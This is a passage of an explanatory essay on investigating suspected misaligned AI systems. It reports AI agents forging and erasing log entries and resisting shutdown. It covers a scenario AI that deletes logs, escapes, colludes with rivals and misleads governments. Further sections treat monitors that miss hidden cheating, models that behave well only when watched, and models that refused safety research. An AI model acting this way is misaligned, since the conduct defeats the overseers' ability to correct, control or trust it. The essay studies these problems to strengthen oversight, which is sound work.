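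The investigators can't be sure they found everything, because a sufficiently good forgery would leave no trace in the transcript. Wijk and colleagues argue that if any agent had managed one, there should also have been some half-successful forgeries, and they found none. This seems a good argument about these agents, which learned by trial and error and told each other about their progress. It would be much weaker for a system that already knew how to forge entries without leaving a trace. Many agents also wanted to erase older entries that showed their cheating. The investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by July 13, but they did not cover the following week, when the agents gained much more control over OpenAI's computers.

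The agents cheated deliberately, but as far as their reasoning shows, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. Any effect on the human investigation was unintended. In the AI Futures Project's story, by contrast, Agent-4 deletes evidence from its logs because it knows that people are about to test it.

Cotra doubts that this difference is a reliable protection. The same models can discuss a user's family problems with some insight, so they can think about people. The agents seem to have got their ideas about the scorer from the ExploitGym paper. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the paper had said that humans read the transcripts, the agents would quite likely have put similar effort into deceiving humans. They might have read the staff's workplace messages to see whether anyone had noticed them. This is still a guess, but researchers could test it by changing what a similar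 group of agents reads about its scorer.

### Did Sol mislead the investigators?

The investigation showed that people depended on Sol, that Sol was unreliable, and that agents had tried to alter evidence, but not that Sol misled anyone on purpose. The investigators noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis.

That is only modestly reassuring, because Wijk and colleagues aren't confident they would have caught it. They had some reason for suspicion, since other copies of Sol had knowingly helped with forbidden activities. Reading about those activities might have prompted Sol to side with the attackers. Cotra called the method "completely not robust" to a model that deliberately withheld the most worrying findings, though she doesn't think Sol did this.

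Sol's ordinary mistakes would have made deliberate ones hard to detect. Suppose an honest but careless AI analyst leaves an important finding out of 30% of its reports, while a saboteur does so in 60%. If you thought there was a 5% chance of sabotage, finding one such omission should raise your estimate only to about 10%. If honest analysts made this mistake in just 1% of reports, the same omission would raise it to about 76%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that making AI analysts more reliable would also make dishonest ones easier to spot. At present, as Cotra observed, someone who finds a strange error will probably blame sloppiness.

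Greenblatt listed four things that made this investigation easier and that he thinks probably won't apply in future:

- The agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language. Future models may do most or all of their reasoning in internal numbers, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.
- The incident was huge, but smaller than he expects later ones to be. He mentioned teams of AIs that run entire companies.
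- The agents were not much more capable than people, except perhaps at a few narrow skills.
- The investigators had no strong reason to think that the AIs helping them would try to sabotage their work.

He also believes that AIs are getting better at large, misaligned projects faster than they are getting better at helping people understand such projects. One incident can't establish that trend, but it does support the narrower claim that an investigator as capable as its suspects may still fail to understand them. Sol was roughly as capable as the agents it was studying, and it gave confident explanations that were wrong.

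People limited the investigation too. OpenAI set the dates, supplied all the data and could redact anything not already public. It also excluded several subjects, including whether its safeguards had worked and how far the agents had got into its own systems. The investigators admitted that they wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. But anyone who worries about what Sol may have left out also has reason to worry about what the company kept out of scope, and there is better evidence for the second problem.

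If Hugging Face had not announced the break-in, there might have been no outside investigation. As Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast, no industry standard or authority required companies to track and report such incidents.

### How to depend less on a suspect AI

The random check on the transcripts is the easiest improvement to copy. Investigators need two records of the same events, preferably kept in separate places, and enough access to compare them. The main drawback is the time required. Wijk and colleagues had a first report ready on August 1 and published the final version on August 26, after two more visits and a much larger search by OpenAI. A government facing an urgent threat might not be willing to wait.

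People could also read more of the evidence themselves. METR already uses both staff and models to check transcripts for signs of cheating. In this case, the investigators checked the most important claims by hand and asked Sol to set out its evidence so that they could follow the argument. They also read passages chosen at random, which protects against an AI that picks only harmless ones. But even a modest sample of complete transcripts would take a long time to read. If 7% of transcripts contain a falsified entry, a random sample of 40 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. At the guessed average length of 3 million tokens, one person would need about three years to read those 40.

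Another way to check an AI's account is to put the original model back into a similar situation and see what it does. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had locked away the main model and barred its own researchers from using it. Cotra thinks restricting access was a natural reaction to legal and public pressure, but a mistake. Researchers could have changed one condition at a time to find out, for instance, whether the agents misbehaved because the tasks were impossible or because the tasks were about hacking. She would have kept the model available for experiments under much tighter security, though it is risky to run a system that has already broken out once.

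Continuous monitoring would leave investigators less to reconstruct afterwards. Cotra wants companies to monitor all training, testing and everyday use, and to keep the tools that detect misbehaviour separate from the ones that reward or punish a model in training. Otherwise, the model may learn to fool the monitor that a later investigation will rely on. A company that keeps them separate gives up an easy way to suppress bad behaviour, and may have to return to an earlier version of the model and retrain it. Since AI systems will do most of the monitoring, the problem of trusting AI would remain but arise earlier.

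Outside experts could help if they already knew a company's systems before anything went wrong. Cotra suggests that companies publish the principles by which they choose and check training tasks, and that auditors privately confirm that the companies follow them. Companies will resist because their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. She thinks society may have to decide that some of this information is important enough to publish anyway. Auditors also need rare technical skills. METR has no legal authority to demand access and works through voluntary contracts, so a company can decline or limit an investigation.

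Cotra's most ambitious idea is to have a different model investigate the suspected AI. Rival companies or countries could jointly examine how an openly available model was trained until they all trusted it, then use it as the investigator. She compares it to a neutral Swiss inspector. It could read confidential records and send out only a short answer, which would protect secrets better than a team of human visitors. Researchers are still testing whether models shield one another, so a different model would not necessarily be honest. Cotra also expects open models to remain well behind the most advanced private ones, and a trustworthy inspector that is much weaker than the AI it investigates may be no more useful than Agent-3, which could not follow what Agent-4 was thinking.

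## Would a rival AI expose the deception?

A model from another company might investigate the incident more reliably than one that took part in it, as Sol had. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in early 2026, explores this idea. Steven wrote it through MATS, a research training programme, with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland. It changes two main assumptions of *AI 2027* by giving OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it and by having Agent-4 resist when people find it out. Kokotajlo admitted that Agent-4's quiet surrender was a flaw in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In the new story, the rival system that examines Agent-4 is honest.

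### An accident that helped

The hospital deaths are part of the reason an honest competitor exists. Besides requiring federal tests, Congress spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. The White House sends more officials to oversee the companies. NeuroMorph, whose model caused the deaths, uses probes for deception much more. Elaris Labs, the third American company, had avoided neuralese because it made cheating harder to catch. Helped by NeuroMorph's research, Elaris trains Elara-3, a model that thinks in neuralese without the bad behaviour Elaris had seen in earlier experiments.

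Steven thinks the fatal accident and a jump in unemployment would also prime the public and the government to respond more aggressively when a whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4. In the scenario, OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. One reader found this far too generous and expected the deaths to stay in the news for only a day. But companies that compete for customers have reason to release powerful models early, and the public then sees more of what can go wrong.

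### The two AIs test each other

The Department of Energy supervises the tests. OpenBrain and Elaris hand over the complete memories and output logs of their models, and officials start several copies of each model, isolated from one another so that they can't collude. In a week the copies devise and run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to think of. They decode each other's neuralese memories, set each other tasks while watching for sabotage, and search each other's internal activity for signs of deception. Elara-3 is tested as well, since nobody can rule out that the examiner is misaligned too.

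Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against its developers. Elara-3 is right, and the evidence from before the tests supports this conclusion. But Agent-4 has deleted entries from its logs, including those showing that it recently let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Agent-4 may not need to lie to cast suspicion on Elara-3, because any system with a long enough record has done something odd.

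The officials isolated the copies that served as examiners, but they protected the evidence less well. Agent-4 had been helping to run OpenBrain's security and could reach its own logs. If OpenBrain had continuously copied the logs to a machine that Agent-4 could not access, Elara-3 could have compared the two versions, much as the Hugging Face investigators compared the message board with the transcripts.

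The scientists call the results ambiguous, but the president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The White House won't run an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", even though stopping might hand the lead to China. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee treats much the same degree of doubt as a reason to carry on. Agent-4's tampering could keep people from being certain of its guilt, but it couldn't convince them that it was innocent. Elara-3 may have mattered less to the outcome than the government's choice of who bore the burden of proof.

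The official report also concludes that a misaligned model this capable could probably protect its aims from further training, so developers would have to start again with a new one. Elara-3 keeps running under strict controls while experts continue to test it.

### How other governments read the verdict

In China, researchers at DeepCent must decide whether to go on running their stolen copy of Agent-4. They ask their own model, Deep-1, to help them interpret the published version of the American report. Deep-1 has secretly allied itself with Agent-4 and encourages them to question the results. Most of the experts remain uncertain, but they lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is, if anything, more deeply aligned than Elara-3, and that Washington condemned it because it would not support American ambitions.

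People might well have dismissed the report without any AI's help. It comes from a rival government, has parts removed and reaches an ambiguous conclusion, and Chinese leaders already think the United States wants to dominate the world. DeepCent also freezes its copies of Agent-4 despite the favourable reading, because it still worries about sabotage and because Deep-1 has become almost as capable. The misleading advice therefore doesn't save Agent-4, and it does more to help Deep-1, which nobody suspects and which keeps running most of the company's research.

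Before DeepCent finishes the shutdown, Agent-4 copies itself to crypto-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world. In November it publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. It then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American power. It concedes that they have reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust Washington less. It promises that they can watch everything it does and switch it off whenever they like.

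Much of this message is true or nearly true. The United States has far more computing power than anyone else, it is trying to build superintelligence, and its case against Agent-4 was ambiguous. The US government responds by threatening sanctions and offering other countries 15% of its AI computing power, along with access to Elara-3. Many accept, but more than a dozen others, including India and Brazil, start using Agent-4 for minor tasks. Agent-4 secretly helps criminal groups, so governments that use it to fight crime see how useful it is.

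The countries that accept Agent-4's offer would have feared falling behind even if it had never written to them. But the offer itself requires a misaligned AI, because only an escaped system could propose itself as an ally against the government that tried to switch it off.

Elara-3 stays honest with its own government to the end, but the truth doesn't become public. When war threatens, Agent-4 and Deep-2, DeepCent's renamed model, offer Elara-3 a settlement in which they leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House, which accepts the offer. The other two AIs tell their governments only about a treaty to limit AI. The few people who learn of the deception from Elara-3 find it convenient to keep it secret, and the official line becomes that concerns about Agent-4 were overblown.

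Kokotajlo thought these events were a little too fast and too optimistic, although similar ones happen quite often in the team's tabletop games. Steven is also more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, which is partly why Elara-3 turns out to be honest.

### Why competitors might protect people

Steven argues that an aligned AI would have an advantage in such a contest because it can tell the truth, which is consistent with every record, while a false story has to be defended wherever someone checks it. People who recognise the aligned AI as trustworthy can also support it. Elara-3 starts out weaker than Agent-4 but overtakes it once the government gives Elaris most of OpenBrain's computing power. A misaligned AI, however, can break laws, cause harm and act without asking permission.

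More companies also make it more likely that one will build an aligned system. If each of three companies had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 66%. If they all used the same method and succeeded or failed together, the chance would stay at 30%.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, made a broader case for competition. Buterin objected that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can equip buildings with sensors and air filters that would make a biological attack much harder. A good chance of partial failure might be enough to deter an AI that already had a comfortable position to lose. By the same reasoning, an AI that expects a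 capable rival to examine its logs may decide that altering them is too risky.

Buterin applies the idea to persuasion. He wants people to have AI systems that run on their own devices and are explicitly loyal to them, so that a superintelligent persuader would face a person helped by a slightly less intelligent AI. Giving everyone such a system would take too long on the scenario's timeline, but he thinks it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key people in companies, many of whom already consult several AIs. He also criticises the plan of making one AI dominant and hoping that it is aligned, because that removes the means of resisting it if it turns out to be misaligned.

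Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that relying on one dominant AI was dangerous but doubted that a loyal rival would be available in time. In the race ending of AI 2027, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them built an aligned system, but he expected the extra work to delay that company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, replied that factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build, so even an aligned AI six months behind might have time to organise a defence.

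Davidson's reply works better for weapons than for a disputed incident, which people may have to resolve within weeks. But an AI investigating another AI doesn't need to match all of its abilities. Elara-3 reached the right conclusion even though it was less intelligent than Agent-4. It failed to convince people because Agent-4 had got to the evidence first.

Yudkowsky raised a more practical difficulty in the same discussion. If defensive AI naturally keeps ahead of harmful AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots, and why did nobody build it beforehand? The technology needed for a defence can exist for years before anyone pays to build the defence. A president could more easily use an independent analyst in a crisis if officials had already chosen, secured and tested one.

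### What rivals could gain by cooperating

Competition between AIs protects people only if at least one competitor wants to expose the others. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher in the discussion, thought that if several superintelligent systems were all misaligned, they would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Agent-4 and Deep-1 do this in Steven's story. Each would prefer to win alone, but neither can, so they mix hundreds of thousands of their copies together until each depends on the other.

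A commenter suggested that people might offer one of the AIs a better deal, such as 80% of the universe for helping to defeat the other two, instead of an equal three-way split. Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't enforce such a bargain, because they would have to check that the AI was keeping its word, and any tools it gave them to do so might contain flaws they couldn't find. Finnveden thought people were unlikely to make a credible offer that large anyway.

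An AI doesn't need such a grand bargain to inform on a competitor, because it may gain simply from the competitor losing computing power or influence. Agent-4 attacks Elara-3's reputation for that kind of reason. But a system with something to gain will make false accusations as readily as true ones, so officials would still need evidence they could check.

The researcher Abram Demski questioned whether even a large number of companies would produce varied systems. The companies would all train on similar data with similar methods, and could all make the same mistake. AI-written text in the training data can also make one company's model act like another's. Two such models might protect each other without communicating, because both had learned to overlook the same thing.

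Spotting what an AI has left out is harder still. Davidson proposed asking an early model for its 50 most promising ideas for defence and asking human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts had an excellent idea that the model had missed, this would be some evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo replied that outsiders could also list many ways for OpenAI to limit its own power, but even if it wasn't pursuing any of the best ten, people would disagree about whether this showed bad intentions. Finnveden thought this comparison was too pessimistic if an AI company's entire staff wanted the defensive work done, since they would have far more control over their AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that, but he had been imagining a company where the leaders already trusted the AI and only a few junior employees were worried.

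### What is a clean report worth?

The arguments above depend on how likely an examiner is to protect a misaligned system and whether a second examiner would fail in the same cases. If half of 200 AI systems are misaligned, officials examining any one of them start with a 50% chance of misalignment. If an honest but imperfect analyst clears 20% of the misaligned systems and 90% of the sound ones, 20 of its 110 clean reports are wrong, so a clean report lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to 18%.

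Now suppose the analyst has a 50% chance of shielding any misaligned system it examines, which means clearing it whatever it finds. It shields 50 misaligned systems and misses another 10 through honest error, so 60 of its 150 clean reports are wrong, and a clean report lowers the chance of misalignment only to 40%. If the analyst always shields misaligned systems, a clean report raises that chance slightly, to 53%, because the analyst still wrongly flags a tenth of the sound ones.

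| Who clears the system | Misaligned systems cleared, out of 100 | Sound systems cleared, out of 100 | Chance that a cleared system is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest analyst | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| Two honest, independent analysts | 4 | 81 | 5% |
| One analyst with a 50% chance of shielding | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Two such analysts, fully independent | 36 | 81 | 31% |
| Two such analysts that always agree | 60 | 90 | 40% |
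| One analyst that always shields | 100 | 90 | 53% |

These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a second opinion helps less than one might hope when the analyst giving it may not be honest. Officials have more doubt after hearing from two independent analysts that might shield the suspect (31%) than after hearing from one honest analyst (18%). A second analyst that always agrees with the first adds no information.

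Doubt about the analyst weakens an alarm less than it weakens a reassurance. A report of a problem from the honest analyst raises the estimated chance of misalignment to 89%. The same report from the analyst that might be shielding still raises it to 80%, because shielding produces false reassurance, not false alarms. Officials should therefore listen to a warning even from an AI they half distrust, unless it has a reason to make the warning up. Agent-4 would have accused Elara-3 whether or not Elara-3 was sound, so its accusation should not have changed the estimate.

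Officials could try to measure how likely the analyst is to shield a misaligned system by giving the analyst systems that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. A colluding analyst that recognised the test would report those systems and protect its real ally, so the measured rate of shielding could be far too low. The method would work better for analysts that are unintentionally lenient, and researchers have found several of those.

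### Do models go easy on their own work?

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as changing software or forwarding confidential documents. A model rated an action either in a fresh conversation or just after producing it, in the same reply or the next one. Models were often more lenient when they had just produced the action.

In the software experiment, the researchers compared the ratings with real test results. In a fresh conversation, a working change got a better rating than a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to about 89% when the model rated its own change in the same reply, and to 92% in the next reply. In another experiment, hidden instructions in the code led the model to write something insecure, and it was up to five times as likely to approve the insecure code if it had just written it. In the simulated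 leaks of confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the danger of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 after leaking the documents itself.

Telling a model that it had written something typically moved its average ratings by less than half a point out of ten. The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when the model judged work by another model or a person. Giving the model more time to reason did not reliably help.

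These results are good news for anyone using a rival as an examiner. Someone with only one model can also remove much of the problem by opening a new conversation. But a company might not notice the problem if it tests its monitor on a stored collection of other systems' mistakes. The monitor may get close to 99% of those comparisons right and then do worse when judging its own actions. Khullar and colleagues did not study long, realistic tasks, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

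They describe the result as a failure that resembles collusion in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. A company can therefore rule out scheming and still have a monitor that lets its own bad actions through, and a monitor's leniency doesn't prove that it is scheming. This bias may not explain Sol's charitable account of the Hugging Face attackers, since Sol was reading other agents' records, not judging something it had just done.

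Models can also favour related models. *Play Favorites (2025)* found that Claude and GPT models tended to give higher scores to answers from other models in the same family, while Llama and Mistral models did not. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias (2026)* notes in its review of earlier work that judges may also prefer the answers of a model trained on their outputs. The paper warns against treating agreement between related models as independent verification. These experiments concern the quality of answers, and a model that favours a related model's answers may still report its misconduct.

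*Chain-of-Models (2026)* bears more directly on who should check whom. The study gave models factual questions along with something that might mislead them, such as a hint that most people preferred a wrong answer, and then had a second model audit the first. When a Qwen model faced misleading appeals to authority, an auditor from the same family raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 74%. An auditor from another family did better on three of the four kinds of bias tested. But no auditor was best against every bias, so officials choosing an outside examiner would need some idea of what they were looking for.

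### Blind spots that rivals share

Models from rival companies are still much more alike than the rivalry suggests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation was 0.78 after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Among human forecasters, it is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

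With a correlation this high, asking several models adds little. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their answers is only as good as using roughly 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with 2.1 if the correlation were 0.2. The comparison with people is loose because the human figures come from earlier research on other questions. Some events also surprise every forecaster, which makes their errors similar even when they reason differently.

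Two other studies suggest that the problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. This happened more often among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight (2025)* also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. Question difficulty did not seem to explain much of this. People will probably rely on AI examiners most when the systems being examined are very capable, and this evidence suggests that a second examiner would add least in those cases.

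These models are old now, and a multiple-choice quiz is very different from an inquiry into sabotage. The studies also measure shared mistakes rather than loyalty between models, and two AIs that misread the same log entry could still be eager to report each other. In the worked example, though, two analysts that always agreed would mislead officials equally whether they had a secret pact or similar training data.

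### Would models spoil the research?

An AI that wanted to protect another could also quietly do poor work on research meant to control the other. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested for this at the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave GPT-5 and three Claude models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. The tasks included preparing training data to change a model's behaviour and choosing a monitor to watch its output. The model under study was sometimes the assistant itself and sometimes a different model.

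They found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some attempts, but people checked a sample and found only false alarms. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help, for example when the research would reduce a model's autonomy. An open refusal does less harm than secret sabotage, because people can see it and find another assistant. It could still delay investigators in an emergency.

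The experiment itself relied on one AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play the users and supply the results of the assistants' actions. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models under test, and two of the others came from the same company. Some models suspected that the situation wasn't real. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for the early Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. Souly and colleagues also point out that a model might commit sabotage only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. For that reason, Agent-4 would have passed such a test.

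Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four newer Claude models in a follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, and again found no unprompted sabotage. The two newest models, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, almost never refused to help. UK AISI did this work as part of a continuing collaboration with Anthropic. Because Anthropic makes all four models, the results don't show how one company's AI would treat another's.

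*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies in which leading models, acting as autonomous agents, sabotaged code, helped with fraud and mislabelled material. Case studies can't show how often this happens, but these give reason not to assume that a model will work honestly just because it did so in one set of tests.

None of these experiments asked a model to decide whether another should be switched off. The Hugging Face break-in, in which no agent reported the others, is closer to real shielding, but those agents were working together and nobody had asked them to inform on the group. They only had to stay silent, whereas an examiner like Elara-3 would have to lie to protect the suspect, because the government asks it a direct question. Researchers could test for shielding directly by telling the examiner that its report decides whether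 the other system keeps running, then comparing its verdicts with those it gives when they have no consequences.

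## Would a fix remove the fault or only its signs?

Even an honest examiner can only tell a developer that something is wrong. To repair the model, the developer usually trains it on examples of the bad behaviour until the behaviour stops, then runs the tests again. The results will look clean whether the training removed the cause or the model learned what the tests detect. In *AI 2027*, a little retraining makes Agent-4's warning signs disappear but leaves its aims intact. In Christiano's story, the penalties for fraud end up rewarding whatever nobody discovers.

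A model may hide a fault deliberately, behaving well because it expects developers to change or withdraw it otherwise. Or its training may have rewarded cheating that went undetected, leaving it with a habit of cheating discreetly but no plan to deceive anyone. A new detector has a good chance of exposing such a habit, because the habit formed around the old detector's weaknesses. But a model that hides a fault deliberately may adapt as soon as it learns how the new detector works.

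### How a penalty can teach concealment

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) analyses the incentives for an agent that earns reward for completing tasks and loses some whenever a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. The monitor misses some violations, which go unpunished.

Suppose completing a task earns 10 points, a detected violation loses 30, and the agent cannot do the task honestly. A crude cheat that the monitor catches half the time earns 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5 points on average. Giving up earns zero, so training discourages the crude cheat. A disguised cheat that the monitor catches 10% of the time earns 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 7 points on average, so training encourages it. Raising the penalty to 100 would reduce the disguised cheat's average to zero. But if the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of honest successes, that penalty would halve the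 average reward for honest work.

Training can reinforce only behaviour that a model tries. A model that never finds a disguised way to cheat may become honest, but longer training gives it more chances to find one, so the analysis concludes that more training can make an agent less safe. It also argues that such an agent learns to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want. Separate training in good behaviour may not help if the agent can distinguish it from ordinary work and follows the rules only during that training. The argument is theoretical, so it shows the direction of the incentives but not how far real models follow them.

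### What happens when developers penalise the reasoning

Models often write openly about cheating in their chain of thought, which makes it a tempting place to apply a penalty. OpenAI researchers studied this in March 2025 by making a model's reward depend partly on a monitor that read its reasoning. Zhou and Tao (2026) summarise the finding in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*: visible evidence of cheating can disappear faster than the cheating itself, leaving a model that still cheats but no longer writes about it.

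Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released. During the run, words about hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

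If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the telltale words would have thought the problem had more than halved.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, because shortcuts often become more common during training anyway.

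Zhou and Tao found that models that cheat at very different rates can produce the same low monitor reading. They trained a small Llama model on programming problems that it could cheat on, and penalised it using monitors that had passed a check beforehand. With two of the monitors, the typical reading at the end was zero in every run. But the model cheated in 9 to 16% of its answers in some runs and in roughly 90% in others, with only the random starting conditions differing. The researchers did three runs per monitor and chose settings in which cheating was already known to be common, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

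### Accidents in released models

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite its policy against doing so. It discovered the mistake with a new automated system. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less revealing, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (CoT is short for chain of thought) mostly agreed. The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about rare events that an average can miss. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected training records, and the grader marks it down only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the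 wish while its overall score for readable reasoning stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such signs at perhaps 3%. OpenAI does not publish how much training it does, which makes the risk hard for outsiders to calculate.

Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function in Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected a much smaller part of Opus 4.6's training, and a miscommunication had affected Opus 4 before that. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after noticing the earlier error. Ordinary human mistakes are enough to explain these incidents, and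 the company failed to prevent a repetition even though no AI was encouraging it to forget.

### Does the model behave well only when someone is watching?

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained reasoning models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Covert actions became much rarer. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and models tend to behave better when they think they are being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests.

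One experiment makes this worry more concrete. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

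Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely on most of a wider set of tests that peralice wondered whether Anthropic had solved the simpler kinds of cheating. The few attempts the grader flagged looked like false alarms, but closer inspection showed that the model had given false descriptions of the numbers in its own code. It seemed to lie, exaggerate and exploit weak graders about as often as Claude Opus 5.5. The investigation took only a couple of days and doesn't identify what in the training produced this pattern, but it shows how a large improvement on one kind of test can leave related faults in place.

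Researchers can also interfere with a model's awareness of being tested. akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* reports that Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. The model was then slightly but consistently more likely to cooperate with misuse and to deceive people.

*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) shows how ordinary training can widen the gap between watched and unwatched behaviour. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, an open model, to want to help as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to know how oversight works. None of this training showed it how to scheme.

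They then gave the model three jobs, each with a company rule that made it less helpful. As a sales agent, for instance, it had to push an expensive plan even on customers who needed only the free one. It could find out from its files whether anyone was monitoring it, and during training someone always was. The reward depended only on the quality of the work and compliance with the rule, so the model would earn the same whether it always obeyed or obeyed only when watched.

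Before this training, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored, depending on the job. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. In one case, the model knew that a charity needed only the free plan. It weighed the harm of overcharging the charity against the risk that a reviewer would take the model out of service, which would stop it from helping anyone else.

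Here the hidden behaviour was kind to customers, but a developer checking only monitored sessions would have seen a model becoming steadily more obedient. The motive was built in deliberately, although nobody had rewarded the deception. The starting traits mattered a great deal. After the same training, a control model without most of them showed no gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour in two of the three jobs, and a partial gap in the third, for other reasons. The effect also appeared fully in one Qwen model and partly in another, but not in Nvidia's Nemotron models.

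### When AI systems help with the repair

A developer may use models to write examples of good behaviour, grade the answers and design the final test. This saves a lot of work, but errors can repeat at each step. Suppose a fault appears in ten kinds of situation, and the model writing the examples, without trying to protect the fault, thinks of only six. If training fixes the fault in those six and the same model writes a test that covers only them, the repair will look complete even though the fault remains in the other four.

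Faults can also pass from one generation of models to the next. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of earlier ones, so if a model has learned to leave things out of its reasoning, later models may learn to do the same. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that training on data written by models can increase a later model's control over its own written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, can do so too. A developer who repaired the older model would also have to check its successors.

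Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in an October 2026 stress test that AI-written training data can pass a safety screen and still make another model misaligned. That test measured what an AI could do when instructed, and the evidence on whether models do such things unprompted is more reassuring. UK AISI's tests of research assistants found no spontaneous sabotage, though once sabotage was under way, Claude Mythos Preview continued it at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6. A company that hands a half-finished repair from one AI to another should therefore check the first AI's work for sabotage.

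Carelessness may be the more immediate problem. Redwood Research expects AIs that do development work to overlook errors like the accidental grading, because current models mostly try to do well on things that training might check. A person could make the same error, but would probably make it in fewer places before someone noticed.

### Repairs that hold, and reasons not to grade reasoning

Training against a monitor sometimes produces honest models. Taufeeque and colleagues, whose coding problems Zhou and Tao reused, found that this happened when the penalty was strong enough and the training kept the model closer to its original behaviour. The control model in the Kimi experiment is also encouraging, since it generally did not learn to distinguish watched from unwatched work even though its training gave it ample opportunity to.

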